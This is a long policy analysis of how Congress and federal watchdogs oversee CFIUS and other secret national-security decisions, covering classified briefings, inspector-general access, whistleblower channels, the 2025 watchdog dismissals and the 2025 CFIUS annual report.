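Representatives swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, although their cleared aides must sign nondisclosure agreements. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of both chambers, but not officials or contractors, from being questioned "in any other Place" about what they say in Congress. A prosecutor therefore can't charge a senator for reading a secret document aloud on the Senate floor.

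Senator Mike Gravel tested the Speech or Debate Clause's protection in June 1971. He read to a subcommittee from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, placed the study in the public record and reportedly arranged for a private publisher to print it. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Clause protected what he and his aides did at the hearing but not the arrangement with the publisher. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) explains that members generally lose the protection when they spread information outside Congress. This includes press releases, newsletters and speeches to voters at home, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Speech and Debate Clause*.

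A member who is immune from prosecution for disclosing secrets can still be disciplined by colleagues. The Senate directs its ethics committee to investigate any leak from its intelligence committee, and the House can apply its own rules to what members say in debate. Either chamber can remove a member from a committee. Officials can also tell that committee less in later briefings, which leaves all its members less informed because of one member's disclosure.

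Each chamber has a formal procedure for publishing a secret over the President's objection, starting with a vote of its intelligence committee. The House committee used its procedure in 2018 to release a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, but President Trump supported its publication.

More often, members who want to warn the public drop hints. Senator Ron Wyden knew from secret briefings that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In May 2011 he told the Senate that people would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Few outsiders could tell what he meant until Edward Snowden leaked the details two years later. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

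### The CFIUS briefing clause

Congress gave some of its members a right to CFIUS briefings in 2007. The clause, now 50 U.S.C. 4565(g), comes from the U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 49*, also called the Foreign Investment and National Security Act. CFIUS must promptly brief any member on a fixed list who asks about a completed case. The list contains:

- both parties' leaders in the House and Senate
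- the chair and senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee
- the chair and senior minority member of any committee that oversees the lead agency, the department CFIUS put in charge of the case
- for deals involving critical infrastructure, the senators and the representative for the place where the American company has its main office.

The list's best feature is that it includes the minority party. A committee normally makes demands through its chair, who belongs to the majority, but this clause lets a President's opponents demand a briefing even when the President's party controls both chambers.

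The local members are in a weaker position, and the representative whose voters work at the factory may learn the least about the deal. The clause allows local members to bring cleared staff, but a representative's own aides can't attend if the briefing includes compartmented intelligence. Without a company's consent, CFIUS may give the company's proprietary information only to a committee that promises to keep it confidential.

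All these members must keep the information as confidential as CFIUS does. CFIUS must keep the companies' filings, the outcome of a case and any conditions confidential. But the companies may talk about their own case, and a member can presumably discuss whatever the companies have made public.

The timing is the clause's main defect. A member has no right to a briefing on a deal until all action on it has concluded. The other routes by which information reaches Congress are no faster, although the U.S. Congress' *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) added two of them:

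| What does Congress receive? | Who receives it? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| A certified notice or report on a deal that CFIUS has cleared | The members on the briefing list | After clearance, possibly in a monthly batch |
| A briefing on the deal | A listed member who asks | After all action on the deal has concluded |
| The DNI's threat analysis | The two intelligence committees | After action on the deal has concluded |
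| A briefing on a recommendation to block a deal | Congress, on request | After the classified annual report mentions the recommendation |

Members can learn from the certified notices which cases they might ask about, which is useful because filings are confidential. But CFIUS certifies in each notice that no security concern remains unresolved, so it can't send one when a buyer abandons a deal because the committee's concerns could not be resolved. Unless the companies complain, a member may not learn of that case until the annual report.

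Listed members can also ask whether a company is keeping to the conditions CFIUS set. This is probably the more useful half of the clause, because conditions can last for years and CFIUS can still act if a company breaks them. Under the 2018 Act, confidentiality doesn't prevent CFIUS from giving information to Congress or an authorised committee. Officials may therefore brief members while a case is open, but this provision doesn't require them to.

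### What Congress did about Dubai Ports World

The 2007 Act followed a deal that Congress had learned about almost by accident. DP World, a company owned by Dubai's government, was buying P&O, a British firm that ran terminals at several large American ports. CFIUS cleared the purchase in January 2006 after a 30-day review, without opening the longer investigation. President Bush and his Treasury Secretary, who chaired the committee, said they had learned of the deal only after officials approved it.

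A Miami port company in a dispute with P&O hired a lobbyist, who took the story to Congress. Within days, members of both parties were demanding explanations. On February 23, Deputy Treasury Secretary Robert Kimmitt briefed the Senate Armed Services Committee and defended the informal contacts that companies have with CFIUS before they file. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* cites the briefing for officials' view that these contacts help staff spot problems before the time-limited review begins.

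Senators wanted to know why there had been no investigation. A 1992 amendment required one when a foreign government controlled the buyer and the deal could affect national security. Officials thought the amendment left them some discretion, but several senators thought it plainly didn't.

Four days later Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, disclosed an unclassified passage from a Coast Guard assessment. According to the passage, gaps in intelligence had prevented the Coast Guard from assessing the overall threat. The Coast Guard replied that it had since resolved its concerns, but the public couldn't judge whether it had, because the rest of the document was classified.

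On March 8 the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal through a spending bill, although Bush had threatened a veto. DP World announced the next day that it would give up the American terminals, and later sold them to AIG, an American insurer.

The new law took another sixteen months. The Congressional Research Service's *Exon-Florio Foreign Investment Provision* records that the House passed its version by 423 to 0 in February 2007 and accepted the Senate's version in July by 370 to 45. Several provisions answer the complaints of 2006 fairly exactly. CFIUS must investigate a purchase by a government-controlled company unless the Treasury Secretary and the head of the lead agency, or their deputies, jointly decide that it won't harm national security. Senior officials must sign the certifications to Congress, which makes it harder for them to say later that nobody told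 them. The Act also required the DNI to analyse the threat in every case. (In 2018, Congress relaxed the rules on signatures but told the DNI to identify gaps in the intelligence, which was the problem the Coast Guard had reported.)

McCusker attributes the Act to a different controversy, the failed 2005 bid by CNOOC, a Chinese state oil company, for the American firm Unocal. That bid worried Congress, but it can't explain the provisions about who signs a clearance, because CNOOC withdrew before CFIUS had decided anything.

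Secret briefings contributed little to this outcome. A business rival raised the alarm, senators questioned officials largely in public, and the most damaging evidence was an unclassified passage. Congress also did not show that CFIUS had been wrong. American agencies would have kept responsibility for port security whoever ran the terminals, and no public evidence suggested that DP World was dangerous. An Arab buyer was an easy target in 2006, and legislators can punish a hybrid body without showing that it made a mistake.

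### A letter in a sealed envelope

In July 2003, Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing from Vice President Dick Cheney and others on a secret programme in which the NSA eavesdropped on Americans' international communications without warrants. He had good reason to worry about the programme but could do little about it. Staff quoted by UPI (2005) said that nobody had briefed him on it before that day.

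Rockefeller wrote to Cheney the same day, by hand, because he couldn't let an aide type the letter. Kalven (2006) reproduces the main passages in *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings*. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so that he could later prove what he had written. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

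In the letter, Rockefeller compared the NSA programme to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge databases. emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007) points out that the Senate voted unanimously to stop funding the Pentagon project the day after he wrote. The press had been attacking that project for months, so senators could debate it and count votes. Rockefeller couldn't tell most of them that the NSA programme existed, and it stayed secret until the *New York Times* exposed it in December 2005.

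After Rockefeller released the letter, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said that senators have significant tools for exerting power over the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). Roberts thought Rockefeller could have raised his doubts with the other briefed members, and said he remembered Rockefeller supporting the programme as recently as two weeks earlier. Rockefeller answered that the administration had failed in its legal duty to inform Congress fully.

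Roberts had a point about talking to the other briefed members, but they were hardly better informed. Tom Daschle, who had led the Senate Democrats, told Newsweek, "You don't even know what questions to ask" (quoted in Kalven). He said that officials left out important facts and that he could not take notes, bring staff or discuss the briefing with anyone.

The administration's use of such a small group was also legally doubtful. Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in January 2006 that the law permits such limited briefings only for covert actions, and that this programme was intelligence collection. She seems to have been right under the statute's definition of covert action.

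### Why Congress doesn't look harder

Political scientists have long disputed whether Congress neglects oversight or just does it in a way that takes less effort. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work to look for trouble. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups find out what an agency is doing and complain, and then they deal with the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and earn them constituents' gratitude. They mostly deduced this from legislators' incentives, with support from earlier studies, and presented no new data.

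Dubai Ports World fits the theory almost perfectly, since someone with money at stake raised the alarm and legislators responded. Secrecy prevents such alarms, because people can't complain about a programme they don't know exists. Hybrid bodies fall in between. A company that loses a deal knows about it and can call its senator. But when CFIUS wrongly approves a purchase, the buyer and seller are both content, so only a patrol is likely to find the mistake. The certified notices and briefings let Congress patrol, provided someone reads the notices and asks for the briefings.

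Amy Zegart gives reasons to expect that few legislators will do much with what they learn in closed briefings. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), she compared oversight of intelligence with oversight of other policy areas, using counts of hearings, interest groups and members' years on their committees. She found that few interest groups reward legislators for overseeing intelligence diligently, that members often leave the intelligence committees before they have learned the subject, and that those committees have weak control over budgets. Her evidence is unusually systematic, though a count of hearings can't measure how good the questions were.

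These incentives should be somewhat better for hybrid bodies. Banks, law firms and local employers care about investment and lobby energetically, and ambitious members want to serve on the banking committees. But most of that lobbying comes from people who want faster approvals, so it probably pushes members to ask more about delays than about missed threats.

Heidi Kitrosser's *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (2008) focuses on how information reaches Congress. She calls the practice of sending secrets to a few members an "information funnel". She thinks funnels are a reasonable compromise between telling everyone and telling no one, provided that the executive can't control how they work and the recipients can consult others when they need to. She relies on constitutional text and history and on the record of the warrantless surveillance programme. That notorious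 case shows how one funnel failed, though not how funnels usually perform. Rockefeller's letter is good evidence for her point about consultation.

Congress has accepted only part of this argument. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee voted to let the intelligence committees, instead of the President, decide when to limit a briefing. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day limit.

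### Britain's choice of committee

Britain has long argued over which legislators should see secret material. Its Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), made up of members of both Houses, oversees the intelligence agencies and may read highly classified material. In 2021, when Parliament was debating the National Security and Investment Act, the ISC asked to oversee the Investment Security Unit, which screens deals under the Act. The House of Lords passed an amendment to involve the ISC, but the government had the Commons remove it.

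Ministers argued that the Commons committee that shadowed the business department should scrutinise the unit, because the unit belonged to that department. They offered that committee an agreement on access to sensitive papers. The ISC replied that a departmental select committee doesn't have the cleared staff or secure premises to examine top-secret intelligence regularly. It also reminded ministers that in 2013 the government had said the ISC's remit would keep up with changes in where intelligence work was done.

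In 2023 the government moved the unit to the Cabinet Office. This weakened the government's argument, but the business committee continued to oversee the unit. The ISC complained again that year in its report on China. After the 2024 election, the Business and Trade Committee set up a subcommittee that covers economic security and arms exports. In 2025 the ISC still had no formal oversight of the unit.

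Each side is right about what the other committee lacks. The business committee understands companies but may not be able to read the intelligence. The ISC can read it but has less experience of judging whether a remedy would ruin a broadband company. American law involves both kinds of committee, letting the banking committees' leaders ask about a deal and sending the threat analysis to the intelligence committees. That seems the better arrangement, although it works only if members of the banking and intelligence committees talk to each other.

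### Does a briefing make a member complicit?

Some critics think closed briefings are worse than useless, because they let officials say that Congress knew. When Rockefeller criticised the surveillance programme in February 2006, CNN's David Ensor pointed out that he was one of the few members officials had briefed, but didn't mention the letter.

Alberto Gonzales, who had been White House counsel, testified in 2007 that congressional leaders at a meeting in March 2004 had agreed that the programme should continue despite the Justice Department's legal objections. Democrats he listed as present disputed this. Gonzales had written notes on the meeting a few days afterwards, but the legislators had no notes to support their account.

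Defenders of the briefings reply that members have plenty of power without disclosing anything. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had led the House Intelligence Committee, said in 2009 that it was "nuts" for members to claim they couldn't do anything. He said he had once complained to President Bush and got a policy changed, but he didn't name the policy, so the public can't check his claim.

Control over funding is the usual example of that power, but it works poorly when a programme is secret. The CIA generally pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Gang of Eight could persuade the intelligence committees not to refill it, but they would have to tell those committees about the operation first. The objection about complicity is therefore largely sound for a programme that only a few members know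 about.

Secrecy restricts legislators less when they oversee hybrid bodies. These bodies' existence is public, the companies can speak publicly, and the President has to announce his decision on any deal that reaches him. So a member who learns something alarming in a briefing can demand a public hearing or propose a new rule without revealing the secret.

A senator can also place a hold on a nominee, which is a threat to object to a quick vote. Wyden had spent nearly three years trying to make public that the NSA was buying records of Americans' internet use from commercial data brokers. Late in 2023 he placed a hold on the nominee to run the agency, and the government cleared the information for release. He published it in January 2024, a month after the Senate confirmed the nominee. Senators can use the same tactic with CFIUS because the Treasury official who runs its daily work, the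 Assistant Secretary for Investment Security, needs Senate confirmation. But in autumn 2025 the Senate's majority began confirming lower-ranking nominees in large batches, which makes one senator's hold on such a post much easier to overcome.

Cutting CFIUS's budget would be a clumsy way for legislators to put pressure on the committee. Under the 2018 Act, its deadlines stop running when its funding lapses, so companies waiting for approval would suffer before any official did.

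Legislators can pass a new statute, as Congress did against TikTok after CFIUS had failed for years to settle the matter. On March 7, 2024, the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard from security officials in a closed session, then voted 50 to 0 for a bill that would force a sale. Two senators unsuccessfully asked the intelligence agencies to declassify what they had heard in a similar briefing so that TikTok's users could judge it. Congress passed the law in April, which suggests that a closed briefing can influence votes when enough members attend. But Congress couldn't make the President enforce the law, and McCusker notes that President Trump had frozen enforcement by February 2025.

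Congress can also pass a statute that gives it a right to information that courts can enforce. Judge Lin enforced such a right in Anthropic's case when she counted the gaps in Hegseth's letters to congressional committees against him.

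## Can inspectors general and other watchdogs get the files?

Officials choose what to disclose in a closed briefing, but an auditor with a security clearance can read the file and look for what they left out. All seven departments that vote on CFIUS cases have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both the department's head and Congress. Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and in 2004 it created a small board to examine how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy. All of these watchdogs have found mistakes by officials, but none has a clear right to see all the information behind a CFIUS decision.

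### What an inspector general can demand

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 because departments' internal auditors answered to the managers whose work they audited. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general under that Act and related laws. The President appoints half of them, including those in the big departments, with the Senate's consent, and is legally required to ignore party politics when choosing them.

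The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* gives an inspector general timely access to all records available to the department that relate to its work. The inspector general can also take evidence under oath and subpoena documents from companies. The department head normally may not stop an audit, investigation or subpoena. When an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the department head must send the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. Recommendations also go to the relevant congressional committees, and the inspector general must post them online within three days, except for anything the law bars from publication.

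An inspector general can't change a decision. If the Treasury's inspector general found that CFIUS had confused a buyer with another firm, the buyer could get its deal back only if the committee or the President agreed to reconsider. They might well agree, because such a finding is awkward to ignore once Congress has it.

### Who can stop an audit

Congress made exceptions for departments that hold particularly sensitive files. The Treasury Secretary controls any audit by the department's inspector general that needs sensitive information about intelligence, or about policy decisions whose disclosure could move markets. A CFIUS case could easily involve both. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary may stop such an audit or withhold the information to prevent its disclosure or to avoid "significant impairment to the national interests". The Secretary must give the inspector general written reasons,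 and the inspector general has 30 days to send them to Congress.

The Treasury Secretary also chairs CFIUS, and so can stop the audit of it. The notice to Congress is the main protection against abuse. The statute names four congressional committees that must receive it. The two banking committees that oversee CFIUS are not named, so they get the notice only if they count among the "other appropriate committees".

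The other agencies in a CFIUS case have different rules:

| Agency | Its part in a CFIUS case | Can its head stop its inspector general on security grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Chairs the committee | Yes |
| Defense, Homeland Security, Justice | Vote | Yes |
| Energy | Votes | The Secretary can withhold certain nuclear and intelligence material |
| Commerce, State | Vote | No |
| US Trade Representative, White House science office | Vote | They have no inspector general |
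| Director of National Intelligence | Analyses the threat | Yes |

Commerce has no such exception. In 2009 GAO searched for all such exceptions and found seven, at the Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve and the CIA. Congress has since added a narrower one for Energy but not for Commerce, and under the U.S. Code each department's special rules apply only to that department. The Commerce Secretary therefore can't lawfully stop an audit of is-informed letters, even one that needs secret evidence.

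GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) found only one instance of an agency head using these powers. In January 1998 the Attorney General delayed a Justice Department report about the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contras and crack cocaine, because publishing it could have exposed a drug investigation. She lifted the order in July, when that investigation was over, and the inspector general published the report unchanged eight days later.

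That is a respectable use of the power, and it suggests that having to explain it to Congress discourages casual use. But it may also mean that officials have easier ways to keep a file from an auditor. They can say that another law forbids them to hand it over, and they don't have to notify anyone when they do.

### The fight over access

Around 2010, the FBI began withholding files from the Justice Department's own inspector general. Its lawyers argued that laws protecting wiretaps, grand jury evidence and credit reports also applied to the inspector general, who had been reading such material for years.

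In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal interpretations bind the executive branch, largely agreed. Its opinion (Justice Department, 2015) let the inspector general see the protected material for some reviews but not others. The Intercept (2015) reported that the excluded reviews were "only tangentially related" to criminal law enforcement or counterintelligence, such as routine financial audits. Congress had tried to settle the dispute in a spending law a few months earlier, but the office thought the law's wording wasn't clear enough to override the older statutes.

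The opinion was a serious reading of badly coordinated statutes. In practice, it let the department decide, case by case, whether its inspector general had a good enough reason to see the files, and the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, objected to that. The council of all the inspectors general, CIGIE (2015), warned Congress that the opinion "sharply curtails" his authority. Later that year, Commerce officials used similar reasoning to withhold companies' confidential trade filings, and their inspector general gave up an audit.

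Congress tried a second spending law, which the Office of Legal Counsel accepted only for that fiscal year. It then passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. An inspector general now has access to the department's records regardless of any other law, unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits what they may see. Grand jury material is still a partial exception, because inspectors general outside the Justice Department must request it from the Attorney General, who may refuse on grounds that include national security and the country's trade interests.

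Under the 2016 Act, confidentiality alone probably doesn't keep the Treasury's inspector general from reading companies' filings with CFIUS, because the committee's statute makes those filings confidential but doesn't mention inspectors general. The Act left in place the Treasury Secretary's power to stop an audit.

### One decision, several auditors

The right of access covers records available to the inspector general's own department. That works well when one department makes a decision using its own evidence, but a CFIUS decision draws on evidence from many departments.

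Suppose the committee opposes a purchase because of a telephone call that the NSA intercepted. The Treasury's inspector general can ask for the Treasury's copy of the DNI's threat analysis. If the analysis gives only the gist of the call, the inspector general would need the NSA's intercept to check it. The inspector general may request the intercept, but other agencies have to help only "insofar as is practicable" and if their own rules allow. Inspectors general can't subpoena federal agencies. If the NSA unreasonably refuses, the inspector general must by law report the refusal to the Treasury Secretary, who doesn't run the NSA.

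The NSA's inspector general could check the translation of the call but has no authority to ask whether the call justified blocking a purchase. The intelligence community's inspector general can follow a report through several agencies, but only for programmes the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for. Nobody in this chain is clearly entitled to check the whole path from the intercept to the committee's vote.

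Inspectors general can close the gap by working together. In 2008 Congress ordered a joint review of the warrantless surveillance programme that had troubled Senator Rockefeller, and five inspectors general carried it out. They interviewed about 200 people and in July 2009 published an unclassified report alongside their secret ones. They called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the White House had at first relied on a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, for its legal analysis. They also found that officials had trouble pointing to cases in which the programme had made a difference. The inspectors general couldn't compel former officials to be interviewed, and Yoo and four others refused.

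Congress has also ordered joint reviews of a subject much closer to CFIUS's work. From 2000 until the requirement expired in 2007, the inspectors general of several departments, including Commerce and Defense, had to examine each year how well the government kept sensitive technology from countries of concern.

Perhaps the best model is the oversight of another interagency committee that the Treasury Secretary chairs, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which watches for risks to the financial system. When Congress created that committee in 2010, it also created a council of nine inspectors general, chaired by the Treasury's, that can set up a working group to evaluate it. CFIUS has no equivalent. Its auditors can volunteer to cooperate, and CIGIE can settle disputes about who is responsible for what, but nobody is required to start a joint review.

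### What auditors have found at CFIUS

GAO doesn't have this problem of divided responsibility, because it can examine any department for Congress. It has audited CFIUS several times. In September 2005 it reported that the Treasury took a narrow view of what counted as a threat and that the committee was reluctant to open full investigations, partly because it feared putting off investors. Four months later the committee cleared the Dubai Ports World deal without a full investigation. Congress acted on the weakness GAO had found only after the deal caused a public row.

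In February 2018 GAO reported that the number of deals CFIUS reviewed had risen by about 55 percent between 2011 and 2016, from 111 to 172, while its staff had grown by about 11 percent. Officials told GAO that the workload left less time to look for deals that nobody had filed and to check whether companies were keeping their promises. GAO recommended that the Treasury work out with the other members how many people they needed. That August Congress gave the committee new hiring powers and let it charge filing fees. GAO's report was only part of the reason, since Congress was already worried about Chinese investment. Suirui's 2020 purchase of Jupiter, which the committee took four years to discover, shows why it needs enough staff to look for unfiled deals.

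A second report in 2018 examined the Defense Department's part in the process and found that some investments that worried defence officials, such as purchases of property near bases, could fall outside the committee's authority. GAO gave the government a restricted version, then published one without the sensitive details.

In April 2024 GAO examined the conditions that CFIUS attaches to deals. It found that the committee had no written, committee-wide process for deciding promptly whether to punish a company that broke them, and no regular way of matching staff to the growing number of agreements. An earlier GAO report that year, on foreign-owned farmland, found that the Agriculture Department had counted the largest Chinese-linked holding twice in data that CFIUS agencies use to look for risky purchases, and that the department was slow to share the data.

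These findings are useful, and nearly all concern staff, procedure and record-keeping. GAO didn't examine whether CFIUS was right about a particular buyer. It has less legal power to get records on that kind of question, because it can sue an agency for records but not for those the President has designated as foreign intelligence. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its requests.

The Treasury's inspector general has published little about CFIUS's judgment either. In 2007 Congress ordered an investigation into why the Treasury had failed to deliver reports on foreign efforts to acquire American technology. The law required a report every four years, but the department had delivered only one, in 1994. This was a good question for an auditor because it is easy to prove that a report is missing without revealing any secrets.

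### The board that read the phone records file

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board went further and judged a secret programme itself. Its five members come from both parties, hold security clearances and examine counterterrorism programmes. The board got its first full-time chairman in May 2013, about a week before newspapers published Edward Snowden's first leak about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

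The board read classified documents, questioned the agencies, heard from critics in public and reviewed a dozen cases that officials had offered as successes. In its January 2014 report, it said it could not find one in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who was sending money to a Somali terrorist group, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded by three votes to two that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it.

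The two dissenters thought the board should have left the legal question to the courts, which had repeatedly approved the programme. They also thought a tool can be valuable before it has stopped an attack. That second point is reasonable, since insurance has value even in a year without a fire. But officials had defended the programme by citing specific successes, which the board could check.

The board's finding mattered because only someone with access to the case files could say whether the programme's successes were real. Civil liberties groups without that access could only argue about the statute, once Snowden had revealed the programme. A federal appeals court held the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended it the next month. Snowden's leak started all of this, so the board is better evidence that a cleared outsider can test a programme people are already arguing about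 than that one will discover an unknown one.

A similar board could ask CFIUS for ten threat analyses and check how accurate they had proved five years later. The existing board can't easily do this because Congress limited it to counterterrorism.

### Telling Congress a secret lawfully

Auditors often depend on insiders to tell them where to look. An official who leaks a classified file to a newspaper risks prison, so in 1998 Congress created a lawful way for intelligence employees to report wrongdoing. An employee can bring the inspector general an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go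 to the committees directly, but must follow the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

The best-known test of this route came in August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, his likely opponent. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, didn't forward it. He asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advised that the President's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority, so the complaint was not an "urgent concern" and the seven-day rule didn't apply.

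The lawyers had a fair argument about the words of the statute, but the inspector general's decision counted for little if the official who had to forward the complaint could reopen it. Atkinson told the intelligence committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, without describing it. The House committee subpoenaed it, newspapers reported on it, and the administration released it to Congress on September 25, about three weeks after the deadline. The House impeached the President in December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he dismissed Atkinson that April.

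The complaint reached Congress largely because Atkinson was willing to reveal that it existed. In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

This route doesn't fit hybrid bodies well. The U.S. Code provides it for people who work in or for intelligence agencies, and most officials who handle CFIUS cases or export licences don't. Those officials can take classified information to their own inspector general. A separate law also protects them if they take it to Congress, provided no intelligence agency classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. A Commerce official could therefore report that a colleague had invented a reason for a licence requirement. A Treasury official who thought the DNI's analysis was wrong would have to be much more careful.

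### What happens when the President fires the watchdogs

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general (18 by the Congressional Research Service's count) in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". They included the inspectors general of Defense and State, two departments that vote on CFIUS cases.

A President may remove an inspector general for almost any reason but must tell Congress 30 days beforehand and, since 2022, give a detailed rationale. The President did neither before these dismissals. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, and in September Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, according to Government Executive (2025). She still refused to reinstate them because he could notify Congress, wait 30 days and dismiss them again, and she didn't think that losing those 30 days amounted to irreparable harm.

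Her reasoning shows how little the notice rule protects, because like *Ralls* it guarantees a procedure but not a result. The rule might still be useful if Congress used the 30 days to test the President's reasons. The notice must also disclose any open or completed inquiry into the inspector general being removed. Two senior senators, one from each party, asked for the missing reasons, and CBS News reported that the judge noted no reply. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she postponed deciding the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled in another dispute over the President's power to dismiss officials. The case was still open in July 2026.

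The President also removed the three Democrats on the privacy board in January 2025, leaving one member, too few to take official action. A district judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July. The President also removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers from retaliation. The district court ruled for the official, but Roll Call's *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger* (2025) reports that the D.C. Circuit let the President remove him while the case continued.

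Inspectors faced other pressures besides the firings. In the autumn of 2025 the White House budget office withheld CIGIE's funding for more than a month, which took the public library of inspectors' reports and several websites for reporting fraud offline. The Congressional Research Service also cites press reports of political appointees in management jobs in some inspectors' offices, and an early analysis that found steep falls in the number of reports from some offices in the first half of fiscal 2026. Staff cuts probably explain part of the fall. Inspectors who want to keep their jobs also have a reason to choose safer subjects than a security decision the Secretary favours.

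### What the Supreme Court decided

The President dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds on which Congress had allowed removal. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who can't be responsible for officials he can't remove. They overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions.

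The justices left open whether the President can remove officials at will if their offices exercise no executive power, and they didn't decide the position of the Federal Reserve. The privacy board has a decent claim to fall outside the rule, because it studies programmes and gives advice but can't issue orders. But its members are still vulnerable, because Congress gave them six-year terms without saying that the President needs a reason to remove them.

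Inspectors general are harder to classify because they mostly write reports but can also issue subpoenas, and many of their agents can make arrests. A law that allowed their removal only for misconduct would now be difficult to defend. The requirement to give Congress a month's notice is a milder limit, since the President can still remove the official when the month is over, and *Slaughter* doesn't mention it. But the government can still argue that if the President must be able to remove an official "at will", he can do so without waiting.

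GAO is safer because it belongs to Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, has a 15-year term, and only Congress can start the process of removing him. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that because Congress can remove him, he may not exercise executive power. Congress can therefore have GAO audit CFIUS, but it couldn't give GAO the power to overturn one of the committee's decisions.

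## What do annual reports reveal, and what do they leave out?

GAO audits CFIUS every few years, but the committee has to report on its own work every year. Outsiders can learn a good deal from its annual report about how busy the committee is and how fast it works, but almost nothing about whether its decisions were right.

### One report, two versions

The Treasury Secretary must send the annual report before July 31 to both parties' leaders on the congressional committees that oversee CFIUS. The U.S. Code requires it to list every notice and completed review, with the outcome, basic information about the companies and any withdrawal. Officials may classify "all appropriate portions" and must publish an unclassified version. Congress can therefore read about a particular buyer, but the public version omits names, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains.

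Congress also listed what the public version must contain. The list covers the numbers of notices, reviews, withdrawals and rejections, and goes into detail on how many days each stage took. If CFIUS takes more than ten business days on average to respond to a notice, it must explain why. The list does not include conditions, penalties or the President's decisions. Legislators may have been hearing from companies about delays, which would explain the emphasis on timing.

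### The figures for 2025

CFIUS released its newest report on August 7, 2026. It publishes more than the list requires:

| What happened in 2025? | How often? |
|---|---|
| Companies filed full notices | 207 |
| Companies filed short declarations | 140, of which CFIUS cleared 92 |
| CFIUS opened an investigation after the first review | 114 |
| Companies withdrew a notice | 61 (they refiled 51, abandoned seven deals over security and abandoned three for commercial reasons) |
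| CFIUS attached conditions to a notice | 25 |
| The President decided a case filed that year | 2 |
| CFIUS was monitoring agreements and conditions at the end of the year | 234 |
| Officials visited a site to check compliance | 40 |
| CFIUS imposed a penalty | No figure |

CFIUS counts more notices than there are deals, because companies that need more time usually withdraw their notice and file another, and CFIUS counts both. Companies refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices before the end of 2025, so the 207 notices represent at most about 170 deals. Chinese investors filed the most notices (33) but weren't in the top three when CFIUS counted each deal only once, presumably because their cases run out of time more often.

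Refiling also makes reviews look faster than they were. Half the cases that went to investigation closed within 91 days, but the count restarts when a notice is refiled. A deal that took six months can therefore appear as two cases that each met the deadline. The averages also exclude the days when CFIUS lacked funding, more than 120 across 2025 and early 2026. They fairly measure how long the committee worked on a case, but not how long a buyer waited. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) would like the next report to measure the effect of the funding lapses.

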